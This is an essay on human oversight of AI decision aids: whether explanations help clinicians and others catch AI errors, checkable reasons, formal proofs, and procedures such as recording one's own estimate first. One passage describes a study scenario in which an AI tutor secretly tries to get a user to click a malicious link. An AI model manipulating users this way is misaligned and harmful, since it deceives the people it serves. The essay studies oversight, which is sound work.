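Many medical systems explain a prediction afterward by showing what influenced it. A heat map colors the parts of an X-ray that affected the result most. A list of feature weights might show that a defendant's age raised a risk score more than any previous arrest did. Both describe, often only approximately, how the software reached its prediction.

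Language models can also write a fluent rationale for an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a rationale usually gives evidence for the answer but does not necessarily reflect how the model arrived at it.

A checkable reason lets a person confirm an answer with much less work than finding it would take. For example, if an AI predicts that a maze has a way out, a line tracing the route is a checkable reason.

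Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that for a single decision, whether people can check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The full list of weights in a large formula is faithful, but nobody can use it to tell whether a particular answer is right. If someone guesses the answer to a puzzle and then works out a proof, the proof doesn't describe how they found the answer, but a reader can still check it.

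Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can help people check it in one task and be useless in another. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, a reader can confirm the answer from the highlighted sentence alone. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader has to finish the review to discover the mistake, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

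### Heat maps for clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested heat maps with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half also saw a heat map with each prediction.

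Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that level, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians had a fair chance to notice the bias from the heat maps. One model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the heat map highlighted an area outside the lungs.

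The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost because of the biased models, but this could be chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the heat maps may have reversed more than half of the loss or none of it.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result from 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether the heat maps helped anyone catch an error.

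Average accuracy can make explanations look more helpful than they are. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person working with the AI. Copying a more accurate AI raises a person's accuracy, so even a meaningless explanation will seem to help if it makes people accept more of the AI's predictions. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reviewed research of this kind in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* and wrote that explanations seemed to make people rely more on both correct and incorrect predictions.

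### Why a persuasive reason can fail

An explanation helps an overseer judge a single verdict only if it looks less convincing when the verdict is wrong. If it is equally convincing either way, the overseer trusts every verdict more but gets no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Written explanations can persuade people almost as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. Among people without AI experience who read a written explanation, 76.7% gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right, and 73.3% gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. People with AI experience were harder to persuade with text. But when the explanation was a bar chart, they switched in 59.0% of the cases where they should have kept their answer and in 53.0% of those where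 they should have changed it.

Several things could make people accept explanations too easily. Some may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. If a heat map matches what a doctor expected, it seems to confirm the diagnosis, and if it doesn't, the doctor may find it easier to explain away the mismatch than to start again. Reading closely also takes effort. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

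A prediction can be right even when the explanation for it is bad. For example, a model can reach the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, so a doctor who rejects every poorly explained diagnosis will reject some correct ones.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. In the study, 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than its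 diagnosis.

The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. Most entries are ranges because the researchers separated cases where the model's accompanying text was right from those where it was wrong. The plain diagnosis also came with some text, but that text contained little or no reasoning.

| What radiologists saw | Model's accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
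|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, briefly justified | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw an AI's reasoning were no better at catching its errors than those who saw little or no explanation. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often but accepted more of the correct ones, which benefits patients because rejecting correct advice also does harm.

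Some of the 7.2 points may also have come from the model being more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. It got one more case right out of 20, which could account for up to five points. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for the model's correctness. They found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where the model did equally well in every format, though this excluded the cases where the format mattered most.

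In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw the model's reasoning followed its correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time when it was flawed. If they had been checking the steps, flawed reasoning should have made them hesitate more. This makes doubtful the researchers' view that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the model was correct.

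Two papers from November 2026 found no clear evidence that explanations help people reject wrong AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four points, but according to the paper, this shouldn't be taken to mean that people recognized wrong advice better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations did not significantly change how often people relied on wrong advice when judging whether claims were true. People still rated the explanations as helpful, and one said that reading them sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic.

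The newer experiments show that people can find explanations useful and make better decisions on average without catching more errors. They don't show that explanations always make people more gullible.

### Two answers, or help with parts of the question

Xu and colleagues tested two methods on 122 questions where a model was least confident. One method showed people the model's two most likely answers, and the other split each question into parts. The table shows how often people's answers were correct, except in the last column, which shows how often the final answer was correct.

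| Questions | No help | Model's top two answers | Help with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 the model got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| 76 the model got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

The only significant improvement over no help came from showing people the model's top two answers, on questions the model got right. People adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. On the questions it got wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes correct. Those who rejected its suggestions were right 28.9% of the time, but that may be because they knew more.

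Every suggested answer came with a brief explanation, so the study can't show whether the explanations made people more or less likely to adopt a wrong answer.

The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to verify. For example, people who had missed a detail in a long story could go back and look for it once the model had proposed an answer. The suggestions did harm on some tedious problems that a careful person could solve alone, such as long nested logical expressions. People seem to have used the model's answer as a shortcut on these problems. They also tended to favor its first suggestion even when the second was correct.

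The model divided each question into about nine smaller ones and answered those for which its confidence was high. People had to answer the rest, about a fifth of the total, and could correct the model's answers. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

This helped with some kinds of questions. On questions about long stories, the final answers were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people without help, but the model alone did equally well and left people almost no parts to answer. People contributed more to questions that required several separate facts, because they could look up each fact independently. The answers were right on 55% of these, compared with 45% for people without help and 30% for the model alone. But on graduate-level science questions, only one of 12 answers was right, while people without help got half of them right. Some of these questions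 required several kinds of expert knowledge. On others, the model assigned high confidence to every part, referred none to people and was still wrong.

Dividing the question into subtasks failed completely when people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away. None were about whether the tutor could be trusted, so even a person who checked every part perfectly would not have answered the original question.

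### When checking is easier than solving

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the risk of accepting a mistake. If following the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it. An explanation should reduce unchecked acceptance only when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task.

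In one experiment, people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some people saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on each side, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A written route ("left, up, right") contained the same information but did not help, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves.

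In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the highlighted route turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so at least some overreliance comes from people choosing how much effort to make.

These mazes were unusually favorable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw and the AI was wrong on one maze in five. A language model can write an argument with no obvious flaw for a false conclusion, and an overseer of a good system sees errors far less often.

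Quick checking could still help with rare errors. In the earlier example of an AI that is wrong in 1% of cases, the overseer spent almost seven hours checking for each error caught. If checkable reasons cut each check from two minutes to ten seconds and let the overseer catch every error instead of half, the time per error caught would fall to about 17 minutes. The overseer might still get bored, but a hospital or company could more easily afford to have every case checked.

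Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier experiments to see when explanations helped a person and an AI do better together than either could alone. By their classification, five of the explanations allowed people to verify the answer, and all five helped in this way. Of the other 24, only three did, and people in those experiments also succeeded with just the AI's answers and confidence scores. The results were already known when Fok and Weld classified the studies, which may have influenced their judgments. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied how hard the explanation was to check.

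Checkable reasons can make even a poor AI useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI is right in only 10% of cases, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time on their own could accept the AI's correct answers and solve the remaining cases themselves, raising their accuracy to 82%. Without checkable reasons, they would do better to ignore the AI.

In many tasks, a checkable reason exists for one answer but not for its opposite. A route through a maze proves that there is a way out, but a dead end doesn't prove that there is none. On a mammogram, software that detects a possible cancer can mark the spot for the radiologist to examine, but it has no single spot to mark when it classifies the whole image as benign. Explanations are therefore least likely to expose a false "benign," the error that leaves a cancer untreated.

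For some predictions, checking the reasons can't show whether the prediction is correct. If an AI predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, an overseer can check whether it used the right facts about the defendant, but can't yet verify the prediction, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of reasons that people can check. A proof may take years to find, but a reader can confirm it by checking that each step follows from earlier ones. Some puzzles are also much easier to check than to solve. Someone trying to color 50 points on a diagram with three colors, so that no two connected points match, might face about 7 × 10²³ possible colorings, but they can check a proposed coloring by looking at each connection once. Computer scientists call a solution that can be checked this way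 a certificate.

A long proof can still exhaust a human reader, and a fluent argument can hide a gap. An AI can avoid these problems by writing its proof in a formal language such as Lean, which a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed logical rules and rejects any that doesn't follow, however persuasive the proof sounds. The check works even if nobody understands how the AI found the proof, and it stays just as strict after a thousand correct proofs.

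A person still has to check that the computer proved the intended statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone forgot the word "positive" when translating the theorem into formal language, an AI could disprove the translated statement by pointing out that 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The computer would correctly accept this disproof, but it would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem. Contradictory assumptions cause a different problem, since any conclusion follows from them.

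The overseer therefore needs to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions. This takes expertise, but for many theorems it is far less work than reading the proof. This arrangement is hard to copy in other fields. A computer could confirm that a diagnosis follows from a list of findings, but someone would still have to decide whether each finding was correct, such as whether a scan really showed a shadow.

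### The case for explanations

The strongest defense of explanations is that most experiments have tested them on the wrong task. A clinician may dismiss a single strange heat map, but a developer who sees that a model's heat maps repeatedly highlight bones has good reason to investigate and can fix the model before it misleads anyone else. Gaube and colleagues, who count this work by developers as oversight, suggest that effective oversight may require information about how a system works and how uncertain its output is. The faithfulness of explanations does matter for this work, because a misleading one would lead the developer to look for the wrong fault.

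Overseers could also learn from explanations when to distrust a system. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who know that a camera's automatic exposure can be wrong in snow and override it without examining how the camera calculated each setting. A radiologist might similarly learn from many explanations that the software is less reliable on a certain kind of tissue. This would give the radiologist evidence about individual cases, even if no single explanation proved a verdict right or wrong.

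Most experiments are too short to show whether explanations help people get better at catching errors over time. Spitzer and colleagues measured radiologists' performance at a single point in time and call for longer studies. People may also learn new ways to do the task, as chess grandmasters possibly did after seeing AlphaZero's lines of play. But people can learn from explanations only if they study them and later find out which verdicts were wrong. A radiologist who never hears about missed cancers could read explanations for years and learn to trust the misleading ones.

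*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that written explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Showing sources might therefore help people catch errors, because it gives them something to check outside the model's own argument. Contradictions help only when the model produces them, and better models may contradict themselves less while still getting some answers wrong.

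### What perfect transparency would leave

Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that an AI system can be understandable in principle but opaque in practice, because it has too many connections for anyone to examine. Developers may also replace it before anyone has finished examining it. A radiologist with complete access to the software's calculations would still have only a few minutes for each mammogram.

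An overseer can sometimes catch an error without seeing the system's reasons. In one of Wood and Rebera's examples, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a security officer catches the error by watching the video and seeing that the person has no weapon.

Even if the AI's reasons let an overseer verify every correct verdict, some errors would remain. The overseer would have to solve the cases the AI got wrong without its help, and would get some of them wrong too, especially if people and the AI find the same cases hard. Overseers would therefore still need the skill to judge cases on their own.

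Transparency would therefore mainly help keep people from following wrong verdicts, and only where checking takes little effort. In the maze experiment, overreliance disappeared when the flaw was obvious, but heat maps on X-rays had no clear effect on how much biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy. For image categories, risk scores and forecasts, most of the problem would probably remain.

Giving reasons might help people learn, as professional Go players may have done once they could see an AI's analysis as well as its moves. But it would not make errors more common or give overseers more practice at working without the AI. Reasons also don't replace trying the problem oneself. Chess students who could ask for the best move got an explanation with it, and they still improved less than students who had to look for the move first.

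## Making one's own estimate before seeing the AI's

A hospital could hide the software's prediction until radiologists have entered their own, much as the chess students had to look for a move first. The radiologists could not copy the software's answer, and they would get practice on every case and leave a record of what they thought. But people who have just made up their minds may pay too little attention to a better answer.

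### Five procedures

The table shows how five versions of the idea would work for a mammogram.

| Procedure | What happens | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record, then reveal | The radiologist enters a category, which stands. The software's verdict appears afterwards. | Independence, practice and a record of disagreements | The patient gains nothing from the software |
| Record, reveal and revise | The radiologist enters a category, sees the software's, then keeps or changes the first answer. | Practice, a record, and the independence of the first answer | Time, and neglect of good advice |
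| Independent double reading | The radiologist and the software read the image separately. A third person or a panel settles disagreements. | Independence, practice and a record | Staff time for every disagreement |
| Delayed or on-request advice | The verdict appears after a pause, or when the radiologist asks for it. | A chance to think first | No record of the first opinion |
| Combination by formula | The radiologist and the software each enter an estimate, and a formula weighs them. | Independence, practice and the use of good advice | Nobody judges the individual case |

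If radiologists record their own answers before seeing the AI's, a hospital can measure their unaided performance and watch for deskilling without switching the software off. But a radiologist who knows a better answer is coming may enter a quick guess. The hospital could discourage this by scoring first answers separately, much as the Weather Service's Western Region scored its forecasters against the guidance.

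Making an estimate before seeing the AI's is difficult in some tasks. In colonoscopy, for example, a doctor would have to inspect the colon once without the software and again with it.

People should also be able to record that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice only to 7%. A hospital that shows radiologists the AI's verdict first may therefore lose a useful warning, since a radiologist who admits they don't know could pass the case to a colleague.

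### The best weight to give an AI

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each estimate a child's bone age, in months, from an X-ray of the hand. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The errors have a standard deviation of 10 months for the radiologist and 5 for the AI. If the final estimate gives the AI a weight of w and the radiologist the rest, its average squared error is

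(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 5²

This is smallest when w = 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8. The table shows the typical error, the square root of the formula, for several weights.

| Weight on the AI | Typical error in months |
|---|---|
| 0 (radiologist alone) | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 1 (AI alone) | 5.0 |

A radiologist who gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.3 does better than they would alone, but worse than if they copied it. To beat the AI, they have to give its estimate a weight of more than 0.6 and still give their own some weight.

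Even at the best weight, including the radiologist's estimate reduces the AI's error by only half a month, and this gain shrinks if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.25, the lowest possible error is 4.8 months. If it is 0.5, the best weight on the AI is 1, and the radiologist's estimate adds nothing. Radiologists who see the AI's answer first and adjust their estimates toward it raise this correlation, which makes their estimates less useful.

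Giving the AI little weight limits the damage from its largest errors. In this example, a weight of 0.3 gives a better result on average than 0.8 when the AI is wrong by more than nine months, which happens about 7% of the time. A skilled overseer would recognize some of those cases, give the AI little weight in them, and rely on it otherwise.

### Egocentric discounting

Psychologists measure how much people use advice by asking for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and asking for a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance they move:

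weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the radiologist first estimates 100 months, the AI estimates 120 and the radiologist settles on 106, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.3. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) uses the term egocentric discounting for people's tendency to give others' opinions too little weight compared with their own.

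*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser seemed poor, 37% when the adviser was described neutrally and 48% when the adviser seemed good. If the adviser is only as accurate as the person and their errors are independent, moving 50% of the way is best, but moving 37% makes the typical error only about 3% larger. Moving too little adds much more error when the adviser is far more accurate. In the bone-age example, even a radiologist who moved 48% of the way would have a typical error of 5.7 months and do worse than the AI alone.

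People learn to use advice better, but not as well as they could. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants gave better advisers more weight, but discounted every type of adviser. They missed an average of 13% of the accuracy they could have gained, even though they received feedback after every trial. In one experiment, the researchers also told participants how they compared with the adviser. So radiologists may discount an AI even if they know it is better than they are.

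*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reviews two possible reasons why people discount advice. They may anchor on their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to confidence in one's first decision combined with little trust in the advice. Asking people to commit to an answer before showing them an unexplained AI prediction could make all of these problems worse.

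Discounting advice may still be a sensible habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants in these experiments would do better to take more advice, but that in the rest of their lives trusting people too much can be disastrous. This is a good defense of doctors who discount an AI that nobody has tested independently, but it is less convincing when a hospital has measured the AI's accuracy on its own patients.

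### Forecasters before and after guidance

In the winter of 1965–66, the US Weather Bureau tested the record, reveal and revise procedure at ten stations. Forecasters recorded their forecasts before and after receiving guidance from more senior forecasters at regional centers, so the test involved human advice rather than automation. Diemer (1966), in *Western Region Pre- and Post-FP-3 Program*, reports that the revised forecasts were, on average, better than both the first forecasts and the guidance.

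The local forecasters also seem to have known when to change their minds, as an overseer needs to. They revised 19% of their rain forecasts for the nearest period, and in those cases the guidance had been about 6% better than their first forecasts. Judging from the published totals, the first forecasts they kept were about 14% better than the guidance. The pattern was weaker for later periods, however, and the program covered only one winter.

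From December 1972 to March 1973, Murphy and Winkler ran a similar experiment on computer guidance with nine experienced forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle. On each shift, the forecasters studied everything except the guidance and recorded a probability of rain. They then looked at the guidance, an early version of MOS, and recorded a second probability, which the researchers treated as the official forecast.

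On average, the forecasters moved 18% of the way toward the guidance in Great Falls and 20% in Seattle. Their scores barely changed. The guidance had scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls but worse in Seattle, where its average forecast chance of rain was 43%, compared with the forecasters' 35%. Ignoring most of it was probably wise in Seattle, but forecasters in Great Falls might have gained by moving further. The two offices gave the guidance almost the same weight although it was more useful in Great Falls, which suggests that the forecasters relied more on habit than on its track record.

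The experiment can't show whether recording a forecast first made forecasters more independent, because none of them saw the guidance first. They had studied all the other evidence by the time they saw it, so Murphy and Winkler expected the results to understate the guidance's usual influence. They also noted that rain in these places depends strongly on mountains and other local features, which the guidance did not yet handle well.

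### Veterinary radiologists who rarely changed their minds

A more recent experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), did compare the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease in the chest or abdomen. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise them.

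People who answered before seeing the AI's answer almost never changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. The AI was right on 94% of findings, and this group on 90%. By keeping their first answers, they gave up most of the benefit the AI could have brought.

Radiologists who saw the AI's answers immediately were more easily influenced by them. They reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who had answered first. Almost all of this difference was in findings that weren't critical to the animal's health. For critical ones, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists looked more carefully.

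Seeing the AI's answers first helped radiologists when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the findings that experts were most likely to agree about, they were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for radiologists who recorded their own answers first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. At those rates, recording an answer first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. But a hospital might still prefer that radiologists answer first if the AI's errors were much more harmful than the radiologists' own.

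These differences are small for a study of 19 people, and the answer counted as correct was only the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The researchers had also chosen images on which experts often disagreed. Some participants may have kept their first answers because going back through 33 items was tedious.

When participants disagreed with the AI, those who had recorded their own answer first were less likely to want a second opinion from a colleague. They also rated the AI as less useful. If recorded disagreements are supposed to prompt a closer look, a hospital should probably send them to a colleague automatically.

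Both groups averaged about three minutes per X-ray, so recording an answer first did not seem to take extra time. But individuals' averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, and a study of this size could easily have missed a difference. A hospital that required an answer first could also lose the time it would have saved by showing the AI's output with the image. In the mammography study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists' average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13 when they saw the AI's marks with the image, although this may be partly because the AI round came second.

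### Physicians and language models

The GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviews looks like a clear case of physicians neglecting advice. Physicians scored 74% without the model and 76% with access to it, while the model alone scored 92%.

A follow-up, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), suggests another explanation. It used the same case format and scoring system with 70 other American physicians, but had them paste each complete case into a customized version of GPT-4. Some saw the model's opinion before giving their own. The others first wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google, then pasted those answers in with the case, and the model gave its own opinion and compared the two. The scores cover possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

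| How the physicians worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| AI's opinion second | 82% |
| AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone.) The AI alone scored 12 points higher than unaided physicians. Physicians gained seven of those points when the AI went second and ten when it went first. Many physicians in the earlier trial may therefore have given the model too little information to get good advice, rather than ignored good advice. The comparison is loose because the trials used different physicians and different versions of the model.

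The order made no significant difference to the overall score. Physicians who saw the AI first scored an estimated 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect patients most directly.

Egocentric discounting could explain this, since physicians may be reluctant to abandon a diagnosis they have written down. When they saw the AI's opinion after giving their own, their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Some of those 83 answers may already have been good.

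Another possible cause is that the AI was not independent either. The researchers had instructed it to analyze the case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. If it repeated a physician's mistake, its agreement would have made the physician more confident in that mistake. A hospital could prevent this by giving the AI the physician's answers only after it has completed its analysis.

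Physicians took about ten and a half minutes per case when they saw the AI's output before making their own assessment, and eleven and a half when they saw it afterward. This difference could be due to chance, but it grew to a minute and a half when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure.

The trial gives hospitals some reason to show physicians a strong AI's opinion first if they want the best answers now. It provides little evidence about how well physicians catch the AI's errors, because the researchers did not plant wrong advice or report how often physicians corrected the AI's mistakes.

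### Forcing people to think first

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for interruptions that make people stop and think before they decide. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to practices in medicine and aviation such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs."

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested an answer, with an explanation, and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. In the three forcing versions of the task, participants saw the suggestion only after choosing for themselves, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button to ask for it. The table shows how often participants picked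 the right ingredient to remove.

| Meals | No AI | AI suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy that people had lost because of wrong suggestions. It didn't improve accuracy overall, which implies that people also used the AI's correct suggestions less. Based on the published averages, when the AI was right about a meal, people's accuracy was about 72% if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% with forcing.

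The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that recording an answer protects people better than making them wait. A recorded answer may not protect them much. If those who chose first did about as well as the forcing groups' average, many of them must have started with the right ingredient and given it up when the AI disagreed. The veterinary radiologists hardly changed their answers under the same procedure, but they were experts doing their own job, while the online participants probably knew little about carbohydrates. People who make their own estimate first still have to decide how much weight the AI deserves, and they can give it too much or too little.

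People liked and trusted the AI less in the versions where they did best when its suggestions were wrong. Forcing also helped more among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait went from 2% to 11% correct on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. The others went from 3% to 6%, a rise that could be chance.

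Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy hard thinking less. Hospitals can't select only staff who enjoy it, and even those staff may enjoy it less at the end of a shift.

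### Third readers and formulas

A hospital can avoid both stubbornness and deference by having someone else settle disagreements. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe Swedish breast screening without AI, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. If either flags something, two radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman.

The study's historical readings show how useful the discussion can be. At least one reader flagged 241 of the 379 women with cancer and 17 of the 379 without. After discussion, the radiologists recalled 232 of the women with cancer and six of those without. If eight in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, discussion would spare about 29 healthy women per 1,000 screened a needless recall, but radiologists would miss one more cancer for roughly every 5,000 women screened.

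An AI could replace one of the two readers. How much a third reader helps then depends on how accurate that person is when the radiologist and the AI disagree. In the earlier example (95% accuracy for the AI, 80% for the person), the AI is right in 190 of the 230 disagreements. A third reader who settled these disagreements with 80% accuracy would correct 32 of the AI's errors but introduce 38, and overall accuracy would fall to 94.4%. A third reader with 90% accuracy would correct 36 and introduce 19, raising overall accuracy to 96.7%. Third readers therefore need more time or skill than the first, and should probably look at the image before they find out which answer came from the AI, because otherwise they may copy the AI's answer.

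For numerical estimates, a hospital could replace the third reader with a formula. *The Future Role of Humans in the Weather Forecasting Process*, by Stern, reports a test of such a formula at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. A program averaged the official human forecasts for Melbourne with automated ones, for one to seven days ahead. Over a year, the official forecasts accounted for 33.4% of the variation in rain, temperature and general weather, while the combined forecasts accounted for 41.3%. Forecasts of fog and thunderstorms also improved.

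The human forecasters could already consult the computer guidance, yet averaging still helped a great deal. This suggests that they had not used the automated information as well as they could have, as one would expect from egocentric discounting. In an earlier 100-day trial, the human and automated forecasts were about equally accurate, and an average of the two would have been clearly better than either, so the people also contributed useful information. Stern warns, however, that forecasting methods often share the same physical principles, so their errors usually overlap.

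A formula also works only if someone knows how accurate the person and the AI are, which is easy to learn in weather forecasting but slow in medicine. Nor can it respond to an obvious failure. If the AI's bone-age estimate was 60 months off because someone had uploaded the wrong child's X-ray, a weight of 0.8 on that estimate would add 48 months of error to the result. The radiologist needs a way to reject the AI's estimate, and a large gap between the two estimates should prompt someone to look again. In the bone-age example, ordinary errors would produce a gap of 30 months or more in fewer than one case in 100.

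People may also put less effort into an estimate that counts for only a fifth of the result. A formula that gives the AI's estimate more weight than the professional's may also conflict with laws such as Washington State's, which requires a licensed professional to make certain insurance decisions.

### Choosing a procedure

A hospital that mainly wants accurate answers from a strong AI has little reason to make doctors commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The diagnosis trial favored showing the AI's opinion first for the decisions that mattered most. For numerical estimates, a formula that combines the person's estimate with the AI's would probably do better than either order, because it can give the AI the right weight without making the person's estimate less independent.

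Independent double reading is better for catching the AI's mistakes, provided the hospital can afford good enough third readers. Letting the first reader revise is cheaper, but it works only if that person knows when to change their mind. The Weather Bureau's forecasters apparently knew when to revise, while the veterinary radiologists rarely attempted it.

To give radiologists practice and measure their skill, a hospital could have them record their own answer before seeing the AI's, and have a colleague review disagreements before anyone acts on the result. Patients would keep the benefit of the software, which they would lose during scheduled work with the AI switched off. The hospital would not have to do this for every case. But a radiologist who read 5,000 screening mammograms a year and recorded a first answer for a tenth of them would see only about four cancers in that tenth, too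 few to measure how well the radiologist finds cancer. The hospital would have to record many more first answers, or add cases whose diagnosis is already known, to measure this.

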